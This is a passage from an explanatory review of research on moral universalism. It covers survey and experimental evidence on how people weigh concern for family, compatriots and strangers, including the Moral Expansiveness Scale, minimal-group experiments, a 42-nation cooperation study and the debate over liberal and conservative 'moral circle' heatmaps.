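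But the rule also records anyone who sincerely puts strangers first as putting them last. An alternative correction that treated the two directions alike gave almost identical results, and most findings hold up in the uncorrected data. The comparison of age groups is the survey's best evidence about what causes universalism, but it is among the least robust. Without the correction, the estimated effect of democracy is no longer statistically significant, and Cappelen and colleagues did not register this analysis in advance, although they registered most of the others.

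The money was imaginary, so respondents gave up nothing by being even-handed. The questions come from an American study, *Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2021), which checked them against choices about real money. People's imaginary and real splits, made a week apart, correlated at about 0.5 after adjustment for measurement error. Two rounds of real splits agreed no better, so the lack of payment does not seem to be the main problem. But even the real money was divided between two other people, and participants could keep none of it. The test shows that they meant what they said about whom to favour, but not what they would give up themselves.

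In a survey of about 6,600 Americans, Enke and colleagues also found that universalists gave less to local causes and more to national and global ones, but universalism was hardly related to how much people gave in total. Enke (2023) remarks in *Moral Boundaries* that, other things being equal, universalists are "great strangers to encounter" and people who favour their own groups are great friends. But other things may not be equal, as with A and B. In the global survey, people who split equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave strangers nothing, so evenness is related to conduct, but only weakly.

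### The dispute over wording

Enke and colleagues asked their American respondents to assume that the recipients had the same income. *How to properly measure moral universalism* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2026) gives five reasons why this wording could distort the answers. The global survey instead used the phrase "same standard of living", which addresses some of these concerns.

The first reason is that prices differ. A dollar buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States, so an American might give a fellow American more just to make the two gifts equally useful. Even when the recipients have the same living standard, the gift still buys more in Ethiopia. Under the logarithmic formula, this would not change the best split, because a difference in prices only adds or subtracts a constant. But respondents who try to equalise what the recipients can buy would still give less to someone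 in a poor country.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also suspect that an American who is told to picture a foreigner on the same income will think of someone from France or Canada rather than Uganda. The same concern applies equally to the global survey, whose respondents may have pictured a foreigner who lived much as they did. That would make them look more even-handed than they would be toward a person chosen at random.

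Recipients with equal incomes may still differ in wealth, since one may own a house while the other is in debt. The phrase "standard of living" largely solves this problem, but it doesn't account for relative status. An income of $20,000 is low in the United States and very high in Uganda, so respondents might favour the compatriot because they imagine someone near the bottom of society.

The last objection is that the groups overlap. About 70 per cent of Americans are Christians, so when an American Christian divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American, the random American is probably a Christian too. The global survey has the same problem with religion and ethnicity, which may be one reason people seemed more even-handed about those groups than about relatives. The overlap could also make countries with a single dominant religion look more universalist than they are.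 In the foreign comparison, the overlap is large only for China and India, each with more than a sixth of the world's people. It should have pushed their answers toward equal splits, so it cannot explain why both ranked near the bottom.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne propose asking about gifts of equal purchasing power to people of similar social standing, and choosing the stranger from outside the in-group. They accept that the results might be the same. Until someone tries the new wording, the finding that people favour their own family and friends seems sound, since none of these objections explains it. The exact share that people give foreigners is less certain.

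### When the state divides the money

People might want the state to be more impartial than they are themselves. Athias and Ventelou tested this in *The Heart Has Reasons That Reason Cannot Understand*, using a 2021 survey in France. They analyzed only the responses of French nationals, who divided 40 euros between a French national and a stranger living in France. Participants first divided the money as their own gift, then said how the state should divide the same sum from its general budget, and finally how it should divide 40 euros of healthcare spending.

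Participants gave the stranger about 10 per cent less through the state budget than privately, and about 4 per cent less through healthcare. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so repetition could explain part of the difference, although a steady drift would not explain why the stranger's share rose again in the healthcare question. The gap was larger among people who did well on a short reasoning test, and it remained after allowing for political views and trust in government.

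Mozi thought people would choose an impartial caretaker for their families. These participants wanted the state to be slightly less impartial than they were, but, unlike Mozi's traveller, they already knew which side it would favour. They may also have thought that a government owes more to its citizens than a private person does. In either case, how impartial people are in private doesn't reliably predict which policies they will support.

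Athias and Ventelou also measured how generously people divided money between themselves and a random recipient. Those who had privately given the stranger relatively more were somewhat more generous in this task, so in France, at least, evenness and the amount of concern are somewhat related. In another task, participants chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Among people with equally even private splits, those who wanted the state to be more even-handed contributed less. Athias and Ventelou suggest that these people would rather help others through taxes than through voluntary gifts. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

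## How widely individuals differ

The sixty-country survey found that people in the same country differed widely in how evenly they divided their concern. Psychologists have designed questionnaires that come closer to measuring how much concern people have.

### Three questionnaires

The psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow thought that fully mature people care deeply for all humanity. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012), in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, tried to measure this with the Identification With All Humanity scale. People answer its nine questions separately about their community, their country and all humans everywhere. One question, which Jarrett (2012) quotes in *In search of the super-humane*, is how much they identify with each group, meaning "feel a part of, feel love toward, have concern for". Answers run from 1 to 5, so the total for all humanity lies between 9 and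 45. Some people give high answers about every group, so researchers also use a "pure" score, which removes the part of the humanity score that a person's answers about community and country would predict.

Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2016) took the image of the moral circle more literally in *Moral Expansiveness*. On their Moral Expansiveness Scale, participants place each of 30 people, animals and other things in one of four zones. The inner circle (3 points) is for those whose welfare they feel obliged to ensure, the outer circle (2 points) for moderate concern with a much weaker sense of obligation, and the fringes (1 point) for minimal concern with no obligation. Participants put something outside the boundary (0 points) if they think moral concern for it would be "extreme or nonsensical". Total scores range from 0 to 90.

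Only 18 of the 30 items are about humans, so the total score is a poor measure of concern for humanity. Someone who puts every human being, including murderers, in the inner circle and everything else outside scores 54. Someone whose inner circle holds family, friends, in-group members and all the animals, plants and landscapes, with everyone else outside, gets the same score.

The third questionnaire measures a belief about duty. Kahane and colleagues (2018) designed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to separate two beliefs that utilitarians usually hold together: impartial beneficence, the belief that we should promote everyone's welfare equally, even at personal cost, and instrumental harm, the belief that it can be right to harm a few people for the sake of many. People's impartial beneficence score is their average rating of five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).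 One statement is that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them. A person like Kant's grieving philanthropist, who helps others from duty without feeling anything for them, could score 7 here but low on identification with all humanity.

### What the scores predict

According to Jarrett, McFarland's team found that people who identified more with all humanity valued American and Afghan lives more equally, knew more about humanitarian problems, and were more willing to give to international charities. Members of Human Rights Watch scored especially high. Close friends and relatives could judge a person's score fairly well, so people were not just answering to impress the researchers.

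These links could arise simply because kind people score high on everything. To test for this, Crimston and colleagues had 289 Americans also complete standard measures of empathic concern and of how readily they take other people's perspectives. The participants imagined that a dictator was about to wipe out a group but would spare it if they volunteered to die painlessly in its place. For each of eight groups, including people from their home town, Africans, prisoners, chimpanzees and ants, they said how many would have to be at risk before they would volunteer, or that they never would.

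| Measure | Correlation with willingness to die | Association after controlling for the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Moral expansiveness | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The last column shows how much more willing to die people were, in standard deviations, if they scored one standard deviation higher on a given measure and the same on the others, which included several moral questionnaires. Both scales add some predictive power beyond empathy, but not much. Adding moral expansiveness to the other measures explained only about 2 per cent more of the variation. Even without controlling for the other measures, its correlation with willingness to die is a modest 0.25. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people in the upper half on moral expansiveness would also be in the upper half on willingness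 to die, compared with 50 by chance.

The link was stronger when participants chose between national and global goals, such as having the world's best hospitals or making medicines available to people overseas who could not afford them. Moral expansiveness explained 8 per cent more of the variation in these choices than the moral questionnaires and background characteristics did. However, this study did not control for empathic concern, and neither study required participants to give anything up.

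There is less evidence about impartial beneficence. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, studied the same effective altruists, organ donors and comparison group as the study of reasoning and empathy described earlier. In all three groups, people who scored higher on impartial beneficence were more in favour of helping others regardless of distance. This is unsurprising, since the two questionnaires measure much the same opinion. The analysis also did not control for empathy. The participants then made 16 choices between a charity that does more good and one that does less, and the researchers donated a real dollar according to one of the choices. Impartial beneficence did not predict these choices among the effective altruists or the organ donors. Moral expansiveness predicted them among the effective altruists,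 and probably among the organ donors.

### One trait or several

McFarland and colleagues thought their nine questions measured a single trait. Reysen and Hackett (2016), in *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, found two factors in three separate samples, meaning that the questions formed two sets, with answers more closely related within each set than between them. Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2021), in *Identification with all humanity*, call the factors bond and concern. Bond is the sense of belonging with people everywhere, and concern includes wanting to help them and feeling loyal to them. The two are related strongly enough that a total score still makes sense, but a person could feel that they belong with people everywhere without wanting to do much for them.

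Hamer and colleagues also tested the scale on 1,930 students in the United States, Poland, France, Mexico and Chile to see whether it works the same way in each country. They found the same structure in all five, and each question was related to the underlying trait about equally closely in every country. Researchers can therefore compare what the scale predicts in each country. To compare average scores, they also need to know that people with the same degree of identification give the same answers everywhere.

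*Beyond WEIRD societies* (Hamer, Penczek and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 9,807 students and found that a version of the scale met that condition in 45 countries. Differences between countries accounted for 11 to 18 per cent of the variation, depending on whether the questions referred to "people all over the world", "citizens of the world" or "all humanity". Here too, most of the variation was between people in the same country, though some of it was measurement error.

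Researchers know little about what produces these individual differences. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* (Hamer and McFarland, 2023) surveyed 313 American students and a representative sample of 1,000 Poles. Those who remembered more childhood contact with people from other groups, such as being friends with them or being helped by them, identified more with all humanity, even after controlling for empathy and several other traits. But adults who feel close to humanity may also be more likely to remember such contact. Earlier studies had found little or no link between identification with all humanity and how strict or affectionate people's parents were.

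### How many people score high

A correlation cannot show how many people care. If everyone's score fell by the same amount, every correlation above would stay the same.

*Efficient Measurement of Global Human Identification and Citizenship* reports answers from 1,369 people representative of the German population in age, gender, income, education and region. When they were asked how much they identified with people all over the world, both the most common answer and the median were "somewhat", the middle option, below "quite a bit" and "very much". The middle option was also typical for four of the other eight questions.

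Respondents agreed least with the questions about using "we" for people everywhere and thinking of them as family, habits close to those Hierocles recommended. They agreed most with the questions about wanting to be a responsible citizen of the world and believing in loyalty to all mankind. So more people seem to approve of the ideal of world citizenship than to feel attached to people everywhere.

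Many more people agree with a less demanding statement. Hamer and colleagues note that in the World Values Survey, most people in 55 of 58 countries agreed with "I see myself as a world citizen". But someone can agree with this because they like to travel, without caring about humanity as a whole.

Crimston and colleagues recruited 117 Americans online and report their average score for each kind of target. Each kind has three examples, so a participant who put all three in the inner circle would give it a 9, and one who put all three on the fringes would give it a 3.

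| Target | Average score (0 to 9) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.90 | 0.40 |
| In-group members | 6.40 | 1.58 |
| Revered people | 5.39 | 1.68 |
| Stigmatised people | 5.35 | 2.00 |
| Out-group members | 4.52 | 1.92 |
| Intelligent animals | 3.85 | 2.35 |
| Villains | 1.10 | 1.77 |

Nearly everyone gave family and friends almost the full score, but people disagreed much more about those further away. If scores for the three out-group members followed a bell curve, about 2 per cent of participants would have put all three outside the boundary, and about 30 per cent would have given them 3 points or fewer in total, an average position on the fringes or beyond. These estimates are rough because the sample was small and not representative. Average totals also varied between samples, from about 44 in three of them to 54 in another recruited through the same website.

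Data cleaning may also hide people with unusual views. Crimston and colleagues excluded anyone who rated villains above family or in-group members and, in the dictator study, anyone more willing to die for prisoners than for people from their home town. They assumed that these participants were not paying attention, which is probably true of most of them. But these rules, together with attention checks, removed 3 to 9 per cent of each sample. If only a few people in a hundred have no concern for outsiders, removing that many participants could make such people look rarer or more common than they are.

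### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people, at the other end of the range, have taken large risks for strangers. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* cites research that found a sense "of belonging to one human family" was the trait most often shared by people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers interviewed the rescuers long afterward and nobody knows how many of their neighbours felt the same and did nothing.

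A few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to someone they have never met. Law and colleagues found that both these donors and effective altruists scored higher than general-population controls on moral expansiveness and impartial beneficence, and that effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence. The donors' result for impartial beneficence is partly circular, because one of the five statements used to measure it is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it.

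The ratings of particular people are more informative. Donors had as much concern for family and friends as controls did, and more for every other kind of person, including out-group members and villains. Their greater concern for strangers does not seem to come at the expense of those close to them. Effective altruists also had more concern than controls for everyone outside their close circle, but less for their own family and friends. In terms of the altruism weight α, both groups had a higher α for strangers than controls did, but only the effective altruists had a lower α for family.

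Effective altruists also agreed much more with instrumental harm than the controls did. Their average was 0.96 standard deviations higher, which would put the typical effective altruist above about 83 per cent of the controls if scores followed a bell curve. The donors did not differ from the controls on this measure. So strong impartial concern can go with a greater willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others. Law and colleagues caution that they measured opinions rather than conduct, and that some effective altruists may have agreed with the statements to show that they accept a philosophy.

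On one questionnaire, the donors valued group loyalty more than the other two groups did, although the researchers had expected such loyalty to get in the way of helping strangers. In all three groups, people who valued group loyalty more were also more in favour of helping others regardless of distance. People who valued loyalty to family more were generally less in favour of it. Law and colleagues suggest that some people may feel loyal to humanity as a whole, or that commitment to a community may give people habits they then extend to outsiders.

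There are reasons to be careful with this result. On a different questionnaire, both the donors and the effective altruists valued loyalty less than the controls did. The analysis that linked group loyalty to helping also compared people with equal scores for family loyalty and five other values, so it may describe an unusual loyalty that is strong toward a group but no stronger than average toward family. Law and colleagues also tested whether the link was stronger among donors with wider moral circles, as their first explanation implies. They found a difference in that direction, but it could be due to chance.

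The samples have other weaknesses. The effective altruists were mostly men and the donors mostly women. The researchers recruited effective altruists through the movement's own forums and social media, where the most committed members are probably more likely to see an invitation. The donors answered after donating an organ, so the experience may have changed how they thought about strangers.

### People who feel little for others

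Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and impulsiveness. Hamer and McFarland note that people with more of these traits tend to identify less with all humanity. The usual clinical measure, the Psychopathy Checklist, has 20 items that a trained assessor scores from 0 to 2 after interviewing the person and studying their records. The most common threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30 out of 40.

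How many people count as psychopaths depends heavily on the test. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of more than 11,000 adults in the general population and estimated that 4.5 per cent were psychopaths. In studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist, the estimate was 1.2 per cent. Most people have few psychopathic traits, some have several, and a small number have many, with no obvious gap in the scores between psychopaths and everyone else.

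Neither figure directly estimates how many people lack concern for others, because some points on the checklist are for impulsive or criminal behaviour. A reckless person with some feeling for others could score higher than a cold but law-abiding one. Psychopathy also differs from sadism, since a person can be indifferent to others without enjoying their suffering, so even the higher estimate is compatible with Herd's guess about how rare sadists are.

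Psychopaths generally seem to lack feeling rather than understanding. Blair and colleagues (1996) found that psychopaths in prison were as good as other inmates at working out what characters in stories were thinking. This fits the example of the swindler who knows exactly what a widow fears. Drayton and colleagues (2018) later found that psychopathic offenders could take another person's perspective on purpose but were less likely to do it automatically, which may be part of how psychopaths differ from other people.

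Something similar may be true of feeling. Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. The offenders showed less activity than other people in areas that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. This gives some support to Batson's claim that people are capable of more than they show. But a brain response doesn't show that someone wants to help, and outside the laboratory there may be nobody to prompt that response.

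### People who want to see it all burn

Some people say they want destruction. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) measured what they call a "need for chaos" by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Another statement described fantasies of a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. In an early version of the research from 2018, 24 per cent of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. About 40 per cent agreed that our social institutions are beyond repair and that we need to tear them down and start over.

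It's unlikely that a quarter of the population meant the first statement literally, though if they did, it would be hard to maintain that nearly everyone wishes other people well. Many people who say that society should burn are probably angry with those who run it, and the statement about institutions could appeal to revolutionaries who hope to make life better for everyone. In a later study of four English-speaking countries, Arceneaux and colleagues (2021) found that some people with high scores wanted to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Only the second group is a clear exception to the claim that people care about humanity.

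Some respondents also answer carelessly or as a joke. In an online Pew Research Center poll, 12 per cent of those under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Hardly anyone has one, so the true share of people with any rare and shocking attitude could be far below what a similar poll reports. People who tell a researcher that they would die to save a distant population don't have to prove it, so kind answers call for the same caution as hostile ones.

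### How near to everyone

Whether nearly everyone cares about humanity depends on how much concern is enough. If any concern at all counts, nearly everyone probably does. Estimates of the prevalence of psychopathy range from about 1 to 5 per cent, and roughly 2 per cent of participants in Crimston and colleagues' first study seem to have put out-group members entirely outside their moral circle. Even if these two groups didn't overlap, more than nine in ten people would belong to neither.

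But some people who are not psychopaths don't care about humanity. Someone can love their family, feel guilty when they hurt a friend, and still put foreigners on the fringes, a category the scale defines as owing them nothing. Perhaps three in ten participants gave out-group members about that much regard or less. If caring means accepting some responsibility for strangers, the evidence supports at most the claim that a majority of people care about humanity.

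## Whether favouring one's own group means indifference to others

Nearly everyone in the studies just described put family and friends ahead of outsiders. The kidney donors did too, so people can favour their own and still be very generous to strangers. But someone who favours insiders might instead be indifferent to outsiders, or want them to do worse, and the favouritism alone doesn't show which. Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities, starting with groups so trivial that nobody had a reason to feel loyal to them.

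### Klee, Kandinsky and a few pence

Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971), in *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, showed English schoolboys slides of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and asked which they preferred. They then told each boy privately that he belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, but they had assigned him at random. The boys did not learn who else was in their group. Each boy worked through a booklet, dividing small sums of money between two other boys identified only by a code number and a group. He could not give any money to himself.

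Some pages offered thirteen pairs of sums, from which the boy had to choose one. These are five of the thirteen:

| Boy in own group | Boy in other group | Own group's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 17 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 16 | 19 | −3 | 35 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

A boy who cared about both recipients, even if he cared much more about his own group, would give 19 to the member of his own group and 25 to the outsider, because both get the most that way. A boy who was completely indifferent to the other group would make the same choice. A boy would choose lower amounts only if he wanted an equal split or wanted his own group to come out ahead. The boys' choices generally showed a mixture of these two aims, even though the groups had existed for only a few minutes. So they were willing to give a member of their own group less money to keep him ahead of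 an outsider, which looks worse than indifference.

A less gloomy explanation is that each boy favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him in return. His earnings depended on what the others gave him. Karp and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, tested this by telling some participants that they would receive a fixed sum whatever anyone else decided. These participants no longer favoured their own group.

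*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of 212 experiments. Favouritism was stronger where people's earnings depended on one another's choices than in dictator games, where the recipient has no say. It was also stronger when both sides knew which group the other belonged to. Both results fit the idea that people favour insiders because they expect favours in return, but a little favouritism remained even in dictator games, so this does not explain all of it. When the same people dealt with both insiders and outsiders, the average gap in how they treated them was 0.27 standard deviations. If the amounts people gave followed a bell curve, the average gift to an insider would be larger than about 61 per cent of gifts to outsiders.

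Tom Lane's later meta-analysis, *Discrimination in the Laboratory* (2016), covered 441 results from economics experiments and found significant discrimination against the other group in only about a third of them. Discrimination was much stronger when participants divided money between two other people, as Tajfel's boys did, than in other tasks. Favouritism is easy in that format because the person deciding gives up nothing, and giving more to one recipient often means giving less to the other. Such tasks are therefore a poor guide to how people treat an outsider when no member of their own group is competing for the money.

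### Sending money to a foreigner

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, removed the rival recipient. They had 18,411 people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Each player had 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and could send any number of them to the other player. The researchers doubled whatever was sent. If both players kept everything, each ended with 10 units, and if both sent everything, each ended with 20. If one sent everything and the other sent nothing, the sender ended with 0 and the other with 30.

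Participants made twelve such decisions, each with a different partner, and were not told what their partners did. Four partners were from the participant's own country, four were from named foreign countries, and four had no stated nationality. The money was imaginary for most participants. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid a random half of the participants for one of their decisions, which made no significant difference.

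People could have kept all their units, but on average they sent 41.5 per cent to their partners, who were compatriots, foreigners or unidentified strangers. They sent compatriots 0.22 standard deviations more than they sent the others. In the pilot study, the standard deviation was about 3.4 units. If it was similar in the main experiment, people sent roughly 4.6 units to a compatriot and 3.9 units, about five-sixths as much, to a foreigner or unidentified stranger.

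Romano and colleagues compared what people sent to foreigners with what they sent to people whose nationality they didn't know. If people wanted to hurt foreigners, they should have sent them less than they sent to the people of unknown nationality. The researchers concluded that people sent more to compatriots than to foreigners because they favoured compatriots, not because they wanted to slight foreigners. This is reassuring, but sending less was the only way to hurt a foreigner in the game.

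Sending 3.9 units to a foreigner does not directly measure concern, either. Each unit is worth twice as much to the partner, so under the formula given earlier, a player whose altruism weight on the partner was above 0.5 would send everything, and a player with a lower weight would send nothing. Many people probably sent what seemed fair, or what they thought the partner would send. Players expected compatriots to send more than foreigners, and this expectation was linked to the favouritism. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with complete indifference to foreigners.

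Participants favoured compatriots on average in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference ranged from 0.05 standard deviations in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but people varied far more within countries than between them. It was no smaller where the rule of law was stronger, kinship ties were looser or more people were religious. This counts against the idea that good institutions lead people to care more equally about compatriots and others. By contrast, several such factors did matter in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, though mainly in comparisons between people in the same country.

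Countries did differ in how much people sent to partners of every kind. People sent more in countries with less infectious disease in the past, longer exposure to the Western Church, and social ties that are easier to form and leave. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but if the pattern is real, a society can become kinder to foreigners while favouring its own members as much as before.

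The experiment also tested whether people favour compatriots to protect their own reputation. Participants knew that half of their decisions would appear on a website, and they sent slightly more in those decisions, to compatriots and others alike. The test was weak because the website identified each person only by two letters and two numbers, so participants had little reputation at stake.

### Helping one's group without hurting the other

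*"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) describes a game that tests whether people want to harm outsiders by giving them the chance to do so. Two groups of three play, and each player has ten tokens to keep or put in either of two pools. A token benefits the player's own group by the same amount in either pool, but in one pool it also takes money from every member of the other group.

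| What the player does with a token | Player | Each of two group-mates | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harmless pool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harmful pool | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Someone indifferent to outsiders would have no reason to prefer one pool to the other, and someone who wished them ill would use the harmful one. Players put almost all the tokens they contributed into the harmless pool. When members of a group could talk beforehand, they gave more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. So most players either gave outsiders' losses some weight or followed a rule against hurting people needlessly. But sparing outsiders required no sacrifice, so any weight players gave to their losses could have been tiny.

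In a comparison condition, players who had only the harmful pool put much more into it than players who had a choice. The altruism weights show how this can happen without hatred. Suppose a player gives each group-mate a weight of 0.8. By contributing, the player gives up 1 unit and the two group-mates gain 2 units in all, which the player values at 1.6, for a net gain of 0.6. If the pool is the harmful one, the three outsiders also lose 3 units in all, so the player will contribute to it only if the weight on each outsider is below 0.2. A player who gives outsiders a weight of 0.1 would choose the harmless pool if there was one and the harmful pool if there was not. How people treat outsiders therefore depends a great deal on whether they have a harmless way to help their own group.

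Players in the laboratory had no history with one another, which may explain their restraint. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" in Intergroup Conflict Between Natural Groups*, ran the game with supporters of football clubs and political parties. They also used a version in which players could help their own group with or without helping the other. Even rivals were generally reluctant to actively harm the other group, except when they objected to it on moral grounds. Greater enmity made people less willing to help the other group but no more willing to harm it.

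Mummendey and colleagues (1992), in *Categorization Is Not Enough*, returned to groups as trivial as Tajfel's but had participants distribute unpleasant noise instead of money. Participants mostly did not favour their own group. Evidently many people who are willing to give an insider the larger reward object to giving an outsider the larger punishment.

These games are evidence that parochial altruism, as Choi and Bowles modelled it, does not describe how people ordinarily behave. People are sometimes both generous to insiders and hostile to outsiders, but generosity to insiders is much more common than the two together. Defenders could reply that the model is about war, and that nobody in these games felt threatened.

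### Terrorist attacks and living standards

Large surveys show a similar difference between harm and help. In *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection*, Bai, Gauri and Fiske (2021) surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, Guatemala, Colombia, Spain, the United Kingdom, Germany, China and Japan. The 5,772 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

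Five statements were about sharing benefits, for example that citizens should accept a lower standard of living if this makes the world more equal. Four were about protection from harm, for example that a terrorist attack abroad is as bad as one at home. On protection, 95 per cent of people scored above the midpoint of the scale, and the average was 5.27. On benefits, 46 per cent scored above it, and the average was 3.39. Americans were the least willing to share benefits (2.93) and Spaniards the most (4.01).

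Bai and colleagues conclude that people think differently about harming foreigners and about helping them. That may be true, but most of the statements about benefits also mention a sacrifice, whereas people can agree that two terrorist attacks are equally bad without giving anything up. One of the statements about protection is merely that a distasteful joke is as inappropriate about foreigners as about fellow citizens. If respondents had been asked whether citizens should accept a lower standard of living to protect foreigners from attack, far fewer than 95 per cent might have agreed. Since most of the benefit statements involve a sacrifice, 46 per cent is arguably the more surprising figure.

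People's answers were somewhat related to what they did. Participants received a dollar to divide between Teach for All, an international charity, and its counterpart in their own country. For each extra point on the benefits scale, they gave Teach for All 4 percentage points more of the money, so someone at the top of the scale would give only about 20 percentage points more than someone at the bottom. Half the participants could also keep the dollar, and they gave Teach for All much less. The protection scale barely predicted donations, though it did predict whether people would refuse to push an immigrant in front of a runaway trolley to save five fellow citizens. But people who scored high on protection also had more empathic concern in general, so they may simply dislike pushing anyone.

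It isn't always clear which policies count as protection and which as benefits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bai and colleagues asked Americans to support petitions to supply masks or vaccines to either the world or the United States. The benefits scale predicted support for sending masks to the world, and the protection scale was the better predictor for vaccines. Their explanation is that people saw masks as a benefit to others and vaccines as a defence against harm, but they admit that they thought of it after seeing the pattern in a preliminary survey. People also disagree on moral grounds about whether a rich country that keeps its vaccines is harming foreigners or only declining to help them, so a politician who wants the public to let foreigners go without can describe the policy as declining to help.

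### The heatmaps

People also argue about whether caring for outsiders takes something away from insiders. Much of the recent argument concerns two coloured diagrams in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019). They show moral circles as sixteen rings, with immediate family in the middle, all people on all continents in the ninth ring, and animals, plants, rocks and finally everything in existence further out. The bright area is near the centre in the diagram for American conservatives and near the edge in the one for liberals.

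Big Think's *The story behind the internet's most viral (and misunderstood) political meme* describes how the heatmap images spread during the fight over closing the US Agency for International Development. People took them to show that liberals care more about aliens and amoebae than about their own families. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security used the heatmap in the same way.

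The images show where each participant clicked when asked how far their moral circle extends, not where their concern is strongest. Under the instructions given in *moral circles* (2024), a blog post that reanalyses the data, choosing a ring also included all the rings inside it. Someone who clicked on "all mammals" was therefore including family, friends and every human being. The bright area in the liberal diagram shows how far out liberals tended to put the edge. The published caption encouraged readers to confuse the two by describing the heatmaps as indicating "highest moral allocation".

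The confusion is easier to understand because the same 131 participants also did a task in which more concern for one group left less for others. They divided 100 "moral units" among the sixteen categories, and this time each category excluded the ones inside it. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). The blog post describes this trend as fairly weak, and only 11 participants called themselves very liberal.

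Waytz and colleagues saw that the limit of 100 units was artificial, so they let another 263 people hand out as many as they liked. Conservatives again gave a larger share to humans, though the correlation fell to 0.14, and political views were unrelated to the total number of units. The researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives differ in how they distribute moral regard but not in how much they have. The second half of this conclusion is shaky, because without a common unit the totals are a poor measure of how much regard people have. One participant handed out a number of units with more than fifty digits, which does not mean that this person cared that many times more than someone who handed out 10.

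The article also contained better evidence against the popular reading. Among 3,364 visitors to a research website, liberals reported more love for all other people than conservatives did, and only slightly less love for their families. Conservatism had a correlation of −0.20 with love for all other people and 0.065 with love for family, which the researchers called exceedingly small.

### Free ratings and a hundred points

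In *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether liberals put distant beings ahead of close ones. They used versions of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which participants rate each target separately. The participants were a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 3,201 people from four earlier online samples and 899 new recruits. Liane Young, a member of the team, also worked on the 2019 article.

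In these free ratings, liberals and conservatives both reported the most concern for their close relationships. According to Dolan, people who rated outsiders highly also tended to rate their relatives highly. Liberals reported more concern for distant targets than conservatives did, but political views explained only about 1 to 3 per cent of the variation. Only the *very conservative* people in the representative sample showed no clear gap between insiders and outsiders, because they reported somewhat less concern for relatives. This result did not recur among the new recruits, so it may mean nothing.

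The 899 participants also divided 100 points among the same kinds of target. In this task, people who gave more to distant targets gave less to close ones. Liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly less to family and friends. But people of every political persuasion gave the most to those close to them.

The trade-off appears only in this task because participants must divide a fixed number of points. Someone who gives 5 more points to plants must take 5 from something else, regardless of how they feel. On the free ratings, the same person can give both the highest score. Like the splits in the sixty-country survey, the points measure how evenly people spread their concern but not how much they have.

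Free ratings also have weaknesses. Some people choose high numbers for everything, which would make ratings of concern for insiders and outsiders rise together even if neither kind of concern affected the other. Most people also give their families the top score, so the scale can't distinguish someone who would do anything for a brother from someone who would do quite a lot. If wide concern slightly weakened the strongest attachments, these ratings might not show it.

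The two tasks therefore measure different things. The ratings suggest that people's concern is not a fixed stock, so they can care about foreigners without caring less about their children. The points task resembles budgeting, which people do have to do with their money and time. Critics of foreign aid are right that a dollar spent abroad cannot also be spent at home, but someone who wants to spend it abroad does not necessarily love their neighbours less.

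People in the 42-nation experiment did face a cost, at least a hypothetical one. *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports that liberals sent slightly more than conservatives overall and favoured compatriots slightly less. These links were significant in richer countries with stronger rule of law, so the American debate may not describe politics elsewhere.

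### Feeling for the other side

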